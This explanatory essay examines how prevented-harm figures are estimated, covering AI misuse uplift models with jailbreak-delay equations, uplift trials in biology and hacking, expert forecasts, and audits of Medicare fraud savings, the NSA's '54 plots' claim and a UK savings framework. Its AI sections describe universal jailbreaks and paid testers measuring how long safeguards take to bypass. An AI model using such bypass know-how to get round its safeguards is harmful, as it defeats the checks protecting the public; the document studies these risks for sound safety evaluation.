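Many organisations began their 2000 financial year before the deadline, and the consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, even though some organisations were poorly prepared. Quiggin concludes that the case for waiting was clear by mid-1999. But much of the repair work was finished by then, so the lack of reported critical failures is better evidence against the last round of spending than against the first.

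## Modelling rare, large-scale misuse that safeguards may prevent

The disasters that AI companies most want their safeguards to prevent, such as a lone attacker starting an epidemic with an engineered virus, have never happened, so models of them can't be checked against recorded deaths as ordinary epidemic models can. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year now, rising to about 1% a year if AI systems could coach attackers through the laboratory work and planning and nobody took countermeasures. Ten years without such an epidemic would be 98.5% likely at the lower rate and 90% likely at the higher one. Those ten years would therefore provide almost no evidence of which rate was right, let alone whether safeguards had lowered it, so any figure for the harm prevented has to come from a model of how attacks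 succeed.

### From testers' hours to expected damage

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out such a model for an imaginary AI developer. It covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The safeguards in the model don't make an attack impossible. They make it take longer, and some attackers give up before they succeed. The inputs are:

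- a, the number of attempts per year;
- D, the average damage if an attempt succeeds;
- f(t), how the time that attackers are willing to invest varies from one to another;
- p₀(t) and p₁(t), the chance of success after time t with no model and with an unguarded one;
- Q, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day;
- E(r), the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

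Experts on the threat estimate the first three and p₀. They use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to estimate p₁ and Q, and paid testers supply E. The expected damage per year is then:

risk with no model = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

risk with the unguarded model = a × D × ∫ p₁(t) f(t) dt

risk with the guarded model = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

Each integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The guarded curve, p₂, is the unguarded one with a delay:

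p₂(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p₁(r ÷ Q)

Suppose an attacker using the model without safeguards would have a 10% chance of success after 60 days and 120 requests. If getting each request past the safeguards takes an extra third of a day, the attacker needs 100 days to reach the same 10% chance. An attacker who would quit after 80 days never reaches it. But if the attacker spends ten days finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on every request, the total delay is only ten days.

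Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the guarded risk minus the no-model risk. (The word more often means how much access to an AI system increases one person's chance of causing harm.) Their printed equation for the no-model risk contains the unguarded curve, p₁, but by their definitions it should contain p₀. A developer who copied the equation would subtract the unguarded risk instead, and releasing the model would appear to make the world safer whenever the safeguard worked at all.

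To measure E(r), the developer gives testers a set of harmful requests and records how long they take to get useful answers. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for succeeding, while members of the public earn money only for the answers they obtain. Because banning testers would interrupt the work, the developer just tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds the time a separate team needed to get around one. Testers can start with whichever requests look easiest, which a real attacker usually can't.

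These assumptions are meant to be conservative, which in a safety case means overstating the remaining risk. A company that wants to publish a prevented-harm figure cannot simply reuse them, because they can bias it in either direction. Using skilled testers makes the safeguards look weaker than most attackers would find them, which lowers the figure. Assuming twice as many attempts, or twice the damage, is also conservative in a safety case, but it doubles the harm that the safeguards appear to prevent.

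### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative. The last two columns show the likely error in the estimated risk added by releasing the model with safeguards, and in the estimated harm those safeguards prevent.

| Assumption | What it leaves out | Added risk | Prevented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
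| Success takes at least two weeks | Quick attacks | Too low | Too low |
| The number of attempts is fixed | People who try only because AI makes it easier | Too low | Too low |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers who share a jailbreak | Right on average | Right on average |
| AI matters only by saving time | Attacks that AI makes more damaging | Too low | Too low |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order, despite refusals | Attackers who skip a refused step or find the answer elsewhere | Too low | Too high |
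| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day | Busy and quiet periods | Either | Either |

Assuming that attacks are independent doesn't change the estimated average loss if the success rates are right, because expected losses add up whether or not the attacks are related. But if one jailbreak spread among many attackers, the assumption would make years with several disasters look rarer than they are. The estimate of added risk could also be too high if the same model helps defenders.

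The request rate is the hardest input to judge. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting it at an upper limit to be safe, which makes sense if more requests mean faster progress. But their equation takes the progress per day as given, so extra requests only add refusals to get past. In the example above, raising the rate from two requests a day to four lengthens the delay from 40 days to 80, which makes the safeguards look better.

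### Thirty million dollars prevented, ten million added

The estimated effect of safeguards depends on the baseline. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year and each success does $10 million of damage. On average, 1% of attempts succeed with no AI model, 5% with an unguarded model and 2% with a guarded one. The first row of the table shows the results. The second row is for a more dangerous model whose safeguards also remove three-quarters of the risk it would add without them.

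| | No model | Unguarded | Guarded | Prevented by safeguards | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $10 million | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| More dangerous model | $10 million | $90 million | $30 million | $60 million | $20 million |

The developer of the first model can truthfully say that its safeguards prevent $30 million of damage a year, even though releasing the model increases the world's losses by $10 million a year. With the equation as printed, that $10 million increase would appear as a $30 million reduction.

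If safeguards block the same share of harm from two models, and one model is twice as dangerous, its prevented-harm figure will be twice as large, although its release also does twice as much damage. A model that gave attackers no help would have a figure of zero. Prevented harm is therefore a poor way to compare companies. It is useful for deciding whether to keep paying for safeguards on a model that the company will release anyway. A decision about whether to release the model should weigh its benefits against the harm it would add, compared with a world where it isn't released but other companies' models are still available.

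The added harm is also harder to estimate, because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the guarded success rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, the first model's safeguards prevent between $20 million and $40 million in damage, and releasing the model adds between zero and $20 million.

### Trials of uplift in biology and hacking

Trials can supply some of the success rates, at least for tasks that resemble parts of an attack. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus. A random half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, while the others could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with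 five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people per group, by the formula used for the medical trials. People with AI did get further on most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

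Uplift appears much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

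The uplift model's output depends heavily on which of these two results is used. If an unguarded model multiplies the hypothetical no-model success rate of 1% by 1.42, Hong and colleagues' unrounded estimate, it adds $4.2 million of damage a year. If it multiplies the rate by 4.16, it adds $31.6 million. Safeguards cannot prevent more damage than the unguarded model would add, so the most they could prevent is seven and a half times larger with the second multiplier. The laboratory result is probably the better guide for attacks that need laboratory work, but it comes from models that were current in mid-2025.

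*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, which Amazon researchers ran before releasing one of the company's models. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

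Only the radiological plans met that standard, although the specialists rated some of the model's help as expert-level in all four fields, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Expert-level help is therefore not the same as uplift. Amazon then trained the model against the radiological requests and updated its filters, and on a retest the model no longer crossed the thresholds. This is good evidence that the safeguards had an effect, but nobody carried out the plans, and the threshold results cannot be converted into deaths or dollars prevented.

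Results for hacking have dated even faster. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial with 157 people for the UK's AI Security Institute. Access to AI chatbots raised novices' completion of the easiest simulated attack by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Most of the estimated effects could have been due to chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. The trial ended in January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April, AI agents could solve all the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. A risk model that used the trial's success rates would by then have been badly out of date.

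### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

The trials also give some idea of how much safeguards slow people down. In the hacking trial, half the people with AI met at least one refusal. Of those, 40%, or about one in five of everyone with access, needed three or more follow-up messages, but a few extra messages take only minutes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

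Professional testers find some newer safeguards much harder to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows that the institute's testers now generally take longer to defeat safeguards, at least for some models and kinds of misuse. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the uplift model as a way to use such measurements to make decisions about release.

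Making safeguards much harder to bypass can prevent little harm. If finding a universal jailbreak takes ten hours instead of one, an attacker prepared to work for three months needs only about one more day, though the same increase might stop nearly everyone who acts on impulse. To know how much harm the increase prevents, the developer needs f(t), the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep trying, which the developer cannot learn by testing the safeguards.

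Someone may also publish a jailbreak after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example settings and found that the risk took three months to exceed the level their imaginary developer would accept, because attackers still needed time to use the model's help. During that time, the developer could repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. If an attack took only days, the developer would not have that time, and a prevented-harm figure calculated before the jailbreak was published would be wrong almost immediately.

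### Asking experts

Where there are no trials, modellers ask people to estimate the risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the median expert put this risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and falling back to 0.4% if countermeasures were also in place.

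The experts' answers follow the same pattern as the hypothetical example. The countermeasures lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, preventing at least 850 expected deaths a year, but leave it 0.1 points above its starting level. AI companies could not take credit for all 850, because the experts were judging a package that combined closed models and jailbreak protection with a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

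Experts' forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. Most of those surveyed thought that no AI system would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how 77 forecasters and experts later predicted the result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The median prediction was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, five times the real share. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, and people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts did best, with 16%.

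The same 77 people disagreed widely about the risk itself. The middle half of their estimates of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Learning the trial's result changed their estimates little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected to change their estimates more, to a median of 0.7%, if a future trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%.

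Righetti expects that, without mitigation, AI coaching would raise the average death toll from epidemics started by lone attackers from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Eleven reviewers of his report put the figures at 2,000 and 8,000. Safeguards that removed the whole increase would thus prevent 12,000 deaths a year by his estimates and 6,000 by theirs. Reading his report may have pulled the reviewers' answers towards his, and both ranges are very wide. With AI coaching, his runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and theirs from 550 to 250,000.

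### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Cyberattacks happen every day, so a modeller might expect firmer numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, built nine models of different attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

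The researchers estimated each factor without AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had AI that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. For one model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight models, Claude simulated the experts.

Human experts and Claude both gave estimates for the ransomware model, and the experts' estimates of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times Claude's. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The total is calculated by multiplying three such quantities, so if Claude's estimate of each were 70% lower, that alone would make the experts' total about 37 times Claude's.

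The method can also produce results that have little to do with attackers. In two of the nine models, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's reasoning that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers. They also attribute it partly to Claude's estimated ranges, which tended to be narrower than those in the original data and lowered the average by excluding rare, very costly attacks.

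Even the baseline estimates of harm are uncertain. In a LessWrong comment, LucaRighetti estimates that cybercrime costs the world roughly $30 billion to $300 billion a year, and warns against trusting a widely quoted figure of more than $3 trillion.

Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out because, they argue, determined attackers can currently get around most of them. They suggest that later versions could multiply by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI's abilities. If that chance applies only to the extra risk from AI, it is 25% in the hypothetical example, because the guarded model adds one percentage point to the success rate and the unguarded model adds four. Leaving the factor out is equivalent to assuming that the chance is 100% and safeguards prevent nothing.

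### Uncertain numbers and false precision

AI companies have mostly avoided such calculations. According to Murray and colleagues, companies usually test whether a model's abilities cross a threshold and add safeguards if they do. This practice doesn't measure the risk itself, so it can't show how much the safeguards reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several releases in 2025 for which companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. It is unclear whether any company's risk reports from 2026 estimate the deaths or losses that its safeguards prevent.

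Such an estimate warrants caution because readers can mistake a figure of 12,000 deaths a year for a measurement and tend to ignore its caveats, as some did with the estimate of deaths averted by European lockdowns. Righetti also notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions from similar models, and that many researchers think estimates for such rare attacks should be only partly quantitative.

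Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy, but argue that "an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model at all". A company that spends money on safeguards without any estimate still relies on a belief about how much harm they prevent, and nobody else can examine that belief. Murray and colleagues add that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. In the ransomware estimates, for example, most of the gap between people and Claude came from the quantities, where better data would help most.

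The uncertainty is tolerable if every plausible input leads to the same decision. In the hypothetical example, safeguards that cost $5 million a year are worth having whether they prevent $20 million of damage or $40 million. But if releasing the guarded model would bring $8 million a year in benefits, the decision to release it depends on which inputs are correct, because the added damage could be zero or $20 million.

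## Incentives to inflate the figures and how auditors check them

When the inputs are this uncertain, publishers have a lot of freedom in choosing an estimate, and most of them gain from a large one. A vendor can charge more for software that appears to stop more fraud. A safety team can defend its budget, and a government agency can show the legislature that it spent its money well. A company facing new regulation can argue that its safeguards already work. Some publishers have the opposite incentive. A bank that announces how much fraud it stopped also reveals how many criminals target it, and an AI company may not want customers to know how often people ask its model for help with weapons.

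A publisher can greatly inflate a figure without making a false statement. Suppose a filter flags $10 million of payments in a typical year, criminals would have taken 30% of that sum if nothing had stopped them, and other controls would have stopped half of the flagged payments anyway. Each row of the table keeps the choices above it and adds one more that raises the figure.

| Choice | Claimed savings |
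|---|---|
| Careful estimate for one typical year | $1.5 million |
| Count every flagged payment as a loss | $5 million |
| Take full credit for payments that other controls would also have stopped | $10 million |
| Use the worst year on record, with twice as much flagged, as the baseline | $20 million |
| Claim three years of savings instead of one | $60 million |

The company could truthfully announce that its filter may stop up to $60 million in potential fraud over three years, which is 40 times the careful estimate. An outsider could not detect the gap without knowing how the company made each choice. Anyone can recalculate Waymo's figures from its published mileage and crash rates, which is unusual.

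### Medicare's certified savings

The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010 required the US government to use predictive models to find improper Medicare claims, and required outside inspectors to certify the resulting savings for the first three years. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched its model, the Fraud Prevention System, in June 2011. The system looks for suspicious billing patterns and sends leads to contractors, who investigate. An investigation can end with a suspended payment, a demand for money back, a referral to law enforcement or the loss of a provider's right to bill Medicare.

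CMS's *Report to Congress Fraud Prevention System First Implementation Year* (2012) estimated that the system had prevented or identified $115.4 million in payments and saved $3 for every dollar spent. CMS called its estimates conservative, but the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) disagreed. HHS OIG's *The Department of Health and Human Services Has Implemented Predictive Analytics Technologies* found inconsistent data, missing amounts and some invalid assumptions. The inspectors could not determine how accurate some of the figures were or how large the errors might be.

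Later data suggest that the errors were large. CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment Fourth Implementation Year* shows that $68.2 million of the first-year total was the value of cases referred to law enforcement. CMS later estimated that only about 6% of the value of such referrals would be recovered. If each kind of first-year saving had materialised at the rate CMS used for 2014, the total would have been about $36 million, counting in full the $11.1 million that CMS credited to providers who stopped billing. The system cost roughly the same amount, so the return would have been about $1 per dollar spent instead of $3.

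Starting with the second year, CMS reported two figures. Identified savings are all the improper payments the system flagged, including money Medicare may never recover. Adjusted savings are the part CMS can reasonably expect to recover or avoid paying, based on the results of earlier cases.

| Period | Identified savings | Adjusted savings certified by inspectors | Return per dollar, identified | Return per dollar, certified |
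|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011–June 2012 | $115.4 million | None | $3 | None |
| October 2012–September 2013 | $210.7 million | $54.2 million | $5.20 | $1.34 |
| 2014 | $454.0 million | $133.2 million | $9.70 | $2.84 |
| 2015 | $654.8 million | None | $11.50 | None |

The government publicised the larger numbers. CMS (2014) announced that the system had "identified or prevented" more than $210 million in its second year, although HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings* had certified only $54.2 million as adjusted savings. The Department of Justice later said in a press release that the system "saved $210.7 million", omitting the word "identified", which had been the only indication that much of the money might never be recovered.

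In July 2015, CMS (2015) announced a third-year return of 10 to 1. Andy Slavitt, then the agency's acting administrator, said, "Very few investments have a 10:1 return on taxpayer money." The inspectors had published their certified return of $2.84 per dollar a month earlier.

### From $586 million to $133 million

The third-year audit, HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015), shows where the difference came from. Contractors had reported $586 million in savings from the system. The inspectors read the case files and interviewed investigators to determine whether the system's leads had contributed anything new, and removed about $132 million where they had not. In one case, a contractor had found a suspicious provider through its own data analysis and was already acting against it. An analyst then noticed that the system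 had flagged the same provider and added the lead to the file, and the contractor credited the system with the full $981,000.

That left $454 million of identified savings. The inspectors estimated how much of this would materialise by applying CMS's adjustment factors, which differ greatly between kinds of action.

| Action | Identified | Share expected to materialise | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
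| Referral to law enforcement | $142.3 million | 6% | $8.4 million |
| Loss of billing rights | $135.6 million | 55% | $75.2 million |
| Demand for overpaid money | $134.8 million | 15% | $20.8 million |
| Review of claims before payment | $24.0 million | 59% | $14.2 million |
| Suspended payments | $9.8 million | 96% | $9.5 million |
| Automatic denial or rejection | $7.5 million | 69% | $5.1 million |
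| Total | $454.0 million | 29% | $133.2 million |

Medicare can stop a payment much more easily than it can recover one. Referrals and demands for repayment made up 61% of the identified savings but only 22% of the adjusted savings.

Even in the certified figure, only $28.8 million came from payments that Medicare had already withheld or refused. More than half, $75.2 million, is an estimate of the improper bills that banned providers would have sent if they had kept their billing rights. Nobody can observe those bills, and a banned provider's owner might open another clinic.

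The inspectors were also generous in crediting savings to the system. In one investigation, other sources had identified the original suspects and the system added two more providers. The inspectors could not divide the $16 million of identified savings between the sources, so they credited the system with all of it. Across all cases, $85.8 million of the adjusted savings came from actions they classed as started by the system, and $47.4 million came from investigations it had contributed to. Leaving out the $47.4 million would lower the return from $2.84 to $1.83 per dollar.

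The certified $133.2 million is therefore an estimate of the money Medicare would keep or recover from cases where the system helped. To estimate how much more Medicare would have lost without the system, the inspectors would have needed to know which of those providers the contractors would have caught anyway. They would also have needed to subtract the cost to honest doctors whose payments the system delayed.

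### The agency's defence of the larger number

CMS accepted the inspectors' recommendation to give contractors better instructions on assigning credit, but said it would keep using identified savings as the main basis for decisions about expanding the system. It gave three reasons. Adjusted savings mattered for a financial audit, but the system's purpose was to find providers with suspicious billing. Recovering the money depended on many other processes. The system also had benefits that were hard to quantify, such as discouraging fraud and helping investigators work together.

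The inspectors replied that identified savings do not give a true return on investment, because Medicare recovers or avoids paying only part of the money. They wrote that decisions about expansion should rest mainly on adjusted savings.

CMS has a point about judging the model itself, because a lead can be correct even if the provider has spent the money before anyone asks for it. Engineers measuring how well the model detects fraud should count that lead as a success. But a return on investment compares dollars spent with dollars saved, and Medicare saves nothing when a debt goes uncollected. Deterrence may be worth a lot, but there is no reason to think its value equals the $321 million that Medicare was not expected to recover or avoid.

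The choice of figure can also lead an agency to expand the wrong part of a system. Suppose CMS can spend $10 million either on models that would identify $50 million in savings through referrals to law enforcement or on models that would identify $30 million through lost billing rights. The referrals look better when judged by identified savings, which are $5 per dollar spent, compared with $3 for lost billing rights. But at the 2014 rates, the referrals would bring in about $3 million, $7 million less than the models cost, while the lost billing rights would save about $16.6 million.

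CMS could not easily have made that comparison for its real models. In 2017, HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* found that the agency could not trace savings to the model that had prompted an investigation and did not judge models by adjusted savings.

### What happened to the identified money

Once the three years of compulsory certification ended, CMS published only identified savings. For 2015 it reported $654.8 million and a return of $11.50 per dollar, and noted that the inspectors had certified its method. The inspectors had also certified the method for adjusted savings, but CMS left that figure out. At the 2014 rates, adjusted savings would have been about $198 million, or $3.50 per dollar. In the same paper, CMS raised the second-year total from $210.7 million to $250.1 million by adding $39.4 million beyond the certified amount.

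HHS OIG's follow-up report, *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* (2019), examines why Medicare could expect only $39.2 million from the $385.9 million in referrals and repayment demands that the system had identified in its second and third years. Some providers had closed, run out of money or disappeared by the time the demand arrived, and others appealed. In one case, CMS counted an overpayment of $5.5 million, but an appeal cut it by $3.8 million and the provider agreed to repay the rest over several years. In another, CMS counted $1.8 million, but Medicare's debt collection company recovered none of it.

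CMS had no standard way to calculate the value of a referral to law enforcement, so the figure could be little more than a guess. One contractor took the roughly $970,000 that Medicare had paid a provider over three years and multiplied it by 65%, the share of claims that had failed an earlier, limited review. CMS recorded the result, about $630,000, as identified savings. Law enforcement declined the case, and when the contractor examined it properly, it found only about $4,000 in overpayments.

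CMS accepted the inspectors' recommendations. Its report for the 2017 fiscal year included adjusted savings, which were more realistic, but combined most of the Fraud Prevention System's savings with those from other anti-fraud work. As a result, the public could no longer use the published figures to calculate how much the system itself had saved.

### The claim of 54 terrorist plots

Secret programmes are harder to audit, because only people with access to classified files can check the claims. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about US surveillance, Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, defended its collection of phone and internet data before Congress. According to *NSA Chief* (2013), a Defense Department news story, Alexander said the programmes had prevented more than 50 terrorist plots worldwide since the attacks of September 2001.

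The number soon settled at 54, but people used it to make different claims. ProPublica's *How the NSA's Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* found that Alexander had usually said only that the programmes "contributed to our understanding" of plots. Other officials and members of Congress said the agency had thwarted 54 attacks. Information can contribute to an investigation that would have succeeded without it, so Alexander's weaker claim could be true of all 54 plots even if surveillance had prevented none of them.

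The total also combined two programmes, one that collected records of nearly all American phone calls and another that collected the communications of foreigners abroad. Only the phone programme was in serious danger of being closed. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Alexander conceded at a Senate hearing in October 2013 that the phone records had helped to foil one plot or perhaps two.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published its review of the phone records in January 2014. It examined individual cases to see what the records had added to what investigators already knew. As Free Government Information quotes the report, the Board found "no instance" in which the programme had directly contributed to the discovery of a previously unknown plot. In the one case where the records had arguably identified an unknown suspect, that person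 was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found the suspect anyway. The records had mostly supplied extra leads about known suspects or shown that a foreign plot had no connection to the United States, which can save investigators time but is not the same as stopping an attack.

In July 2014, however, the board reported that the foreign surveillance programme had led to "well over 100 arrests", according to SecurityWeek. The Washington Times (2014) adds that the programme had identified previously unknown terrorists, although in about 20 of the cases the board reviewed, the data had supported an investigation already under way. Arrests also cannot be counted as prevented attacks, because some of those arrested might never have carried one out.

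*Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) describes the board's later and more direct test of the phone records, which covered a smaller programme that had replaced the original one. Intelligence reports cited the smaller programme's records 15 times between 2015 and 2019, but only two of those reports gave the FBI information it did not have from another source. One of the two led the FBI to check a person and take no further action. Counting only unique information is a form of last-added credit, and it reduced 15 apparent successes to at most one.

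### A framework for estimating savings

Governments have since tried to set rules for such figures before anyone publishes them. The *Fraud Prevention Savings Framework*, which Britain and Australia issued with an international forum in May 2026, lists four main ways for a public body to estimate what would have happened without a new control:

- ask experts ("key informant");
- assume that the existing rate of fraud and error would continue ("logically constructed");
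- compare changes in a group that has the control and a group that does not ("difference-in-difference");
- predict the losses with a statistical model ("statistically created").

The framework mentions experiments with a control group but does not list them among the most relevant methods. A public body could often run such an experiment by introducing a safeguard in a random half of its offices first.

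By default, a public body should claim savings for no more than two years, because guesses about people's behaviour become less reliable further into the future. It can claim for longer if the evidence supports this or the scheme has a fixed end date. In Britain, an independent Prevention Panel meets every quarter to review the methods. The framework recommends that such panels include economists and statisticians and change their members regularly. Approved methods go into a Methodology Bank, where other public bodies can copy them. After a control has taken effect, the body should measure losses again, and the panel should say whether the new evidence confirms the forecast or lowers it.

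The framework illustrates the calculation over five years with an invented green-homes subsidy that has a digital claims process and a compliance team. A risk assessment finds that 10% of the first year's spending went to fraud and error, and officials assume that this rate would continue. The digital process starts halfway through the second year. Its 72% reduction in losses is based on estimates that the old paper form causes 80% of the losses and that the new process will stop 90% of those.

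| Year | Spending | Expected loss at 10% | Prevented by digital process | Recovered by team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $20.0 million | $0 | $10.0 million |
| 2 | $216 million | $21.6 million | $7.8 million | $6.9 million |
| 3 | $233 million | $23.3 million | $16.8 million | $3.3 million |
| 4 | $252 million | $25.2 million | $18.1 million | $3.5 million |
| 5 | $272 million | $27.2 million | $19.6 million | $3.8 million |
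| Total | $1,173 million | $117.3 million | $62.3 million | $27.5 million |

The digital process is also expected to save $3.5 million in investigation costs, bringing the total benefit to $93.3 million. The framework contains arithmetic slips. It gives the digital process's total as $54.53 million in one place and $62.28 million in another, and only the second matches the yearly figures. Its combined return of 7 to 1 uses costs of $13.02 million, but its text puts the costs at $15.02 million, which would make the return about 6 to 1.

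The choice of period matters more than these slips. Officials claim three and a half years of savings from the digital process because the scheme has an end date. Under the two-year default, they could claim only about $33.6 million, 46% less.

### Baselines that stand still

The scheme's baseline is "logically constructed", so the entire savings figure depends on the assumption that losses would have stayed at 10% of spending for five years. That is doubtful for a new scheme, because errors might fall as installers learn to fill in the form properly, and fraud might rise as criminals learn how easy the scheme is to cheat.

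Suppose the rate would have fallen by one percentage point a year without the digital process, from 10% in the first year to 6% in the fifth. The process would then prevent about $45 million instead of $62.3 million.

Measuring losses again would not reveal this mistake, and could make it worse. In the fifth year, the process would remove 72% of a 6% loss rate, leaving losses at 1.7% of spending. A reviewer who compared that with the original 10% would credit the process with preventing $22.6 million in losses that year. That is more than the forecast of $19.6 million, but the process would have prevented only $11.8 million. A second measurement can correct the estimate of actual losses, but officials would need a comparison group, such as a similar scheme that kept the paper form, to estimate what losses would have been without the process.

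An unusually bad year also makes a poor baseline. Officials are most likely to add controls after losses have jumped, and losses that jumped partly by chance tend to fall back even if nobody does anything.

The drop in payments after a new control can also include money that honest people should have received. The framework gives the example of a travel subsidy that introduces extra checks. If claims then fall and nothing else has changed, it says the fall can reasonably be attributed to the checks. Even if the checks did cause the fall, some eligible travellers may have given up because they could not find the right document. Counting their lost subsidies as savings would record a harm caused by the safeguard as a benefit.

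A British grant scheme in the framework reported very little fraud and error in its first year. It then introduced checks on identity, eligibility and completed work, and officials used what the checks detected to estimate that the earlier level had been 55%. A year later the level was 2%, and officials claimed savings of £422 million. The checks may well have exposed fraud that nobody had looked for, but if they also rejected valid applications, those mistakes raised the estimate of earlier losses and therefore the claimed savings.

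A fixed baseline is more convincing when a lot of data supports it. When Britain's Department for Work and Pensions stops an incorrect benefit payment, it multiplies the monthly overpayment by the number of months the error would probably have continued. The department bases those durations on hundreds of thousands of past cases. Doubling the assumed duration still doubles the estimated savings, but an auditor can check the duration against the records.

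### Targets and budgets

The framework warns that measuring savings can create bad incentives. Public bodies may choose controls that produce large financial figures over ones that do more to protect a programme. They may pursue easy cases to meet a target, or manipulate the figures if more funding depends on them. The framework recommends using several measures and not tying a team's budget to any single one.

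That advice is hard to follow while using the figures as the framework intends. The framework repeatedly recommends using savings estimates to win investment in fraud prevention, and it includes a section on "developing a persuasive narrative". A team that needs a large estimate to get funding has the incentive the framework warns about, even if its budget isn't formally tied to the estimate.

British departments also have savings targets. According to the Public Sector Fraud Authority (2026), 14 departments had a combined target of £331.4 million for 2023/24 and £409.9 million for the following year. This is a 24% increase, but the authority reports it as 29%. The 29% matches the rise to £428.4 million, a total that includes public bodies that had not set targets with the authority before. The chief executive's statement describes the same 29% as an increase in "counter fraud outcomes",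 although it compares targets.

The authority also reports more than £480 million in audited benefits from its own services. Audits make the total more credible, but it still depends on what the rules allow a body to count. For example, data matching led to the cancellation of 21,979 disabled parking permits whose holders had died, but cancelling a permit prevents a loss only if somebody would otherwise have used it. Another £165.7 million came through partial repayments and a process that stops companies from dissolving while they owe money on pandemic loans. Stopping a dissolution preserves a chance of collecting the debt, which is worth less than the debt itself.

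### What AI and platform rules require

AI companies face no equivalent of the Medicare certification. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, test their safeguards and report the results to the EU's AI Office. They also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. The estimate is mainly meant to show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To calculate how much harm the safeguards prevented, a developer would also have to estimate the risk without them and subtract the remaining risk.

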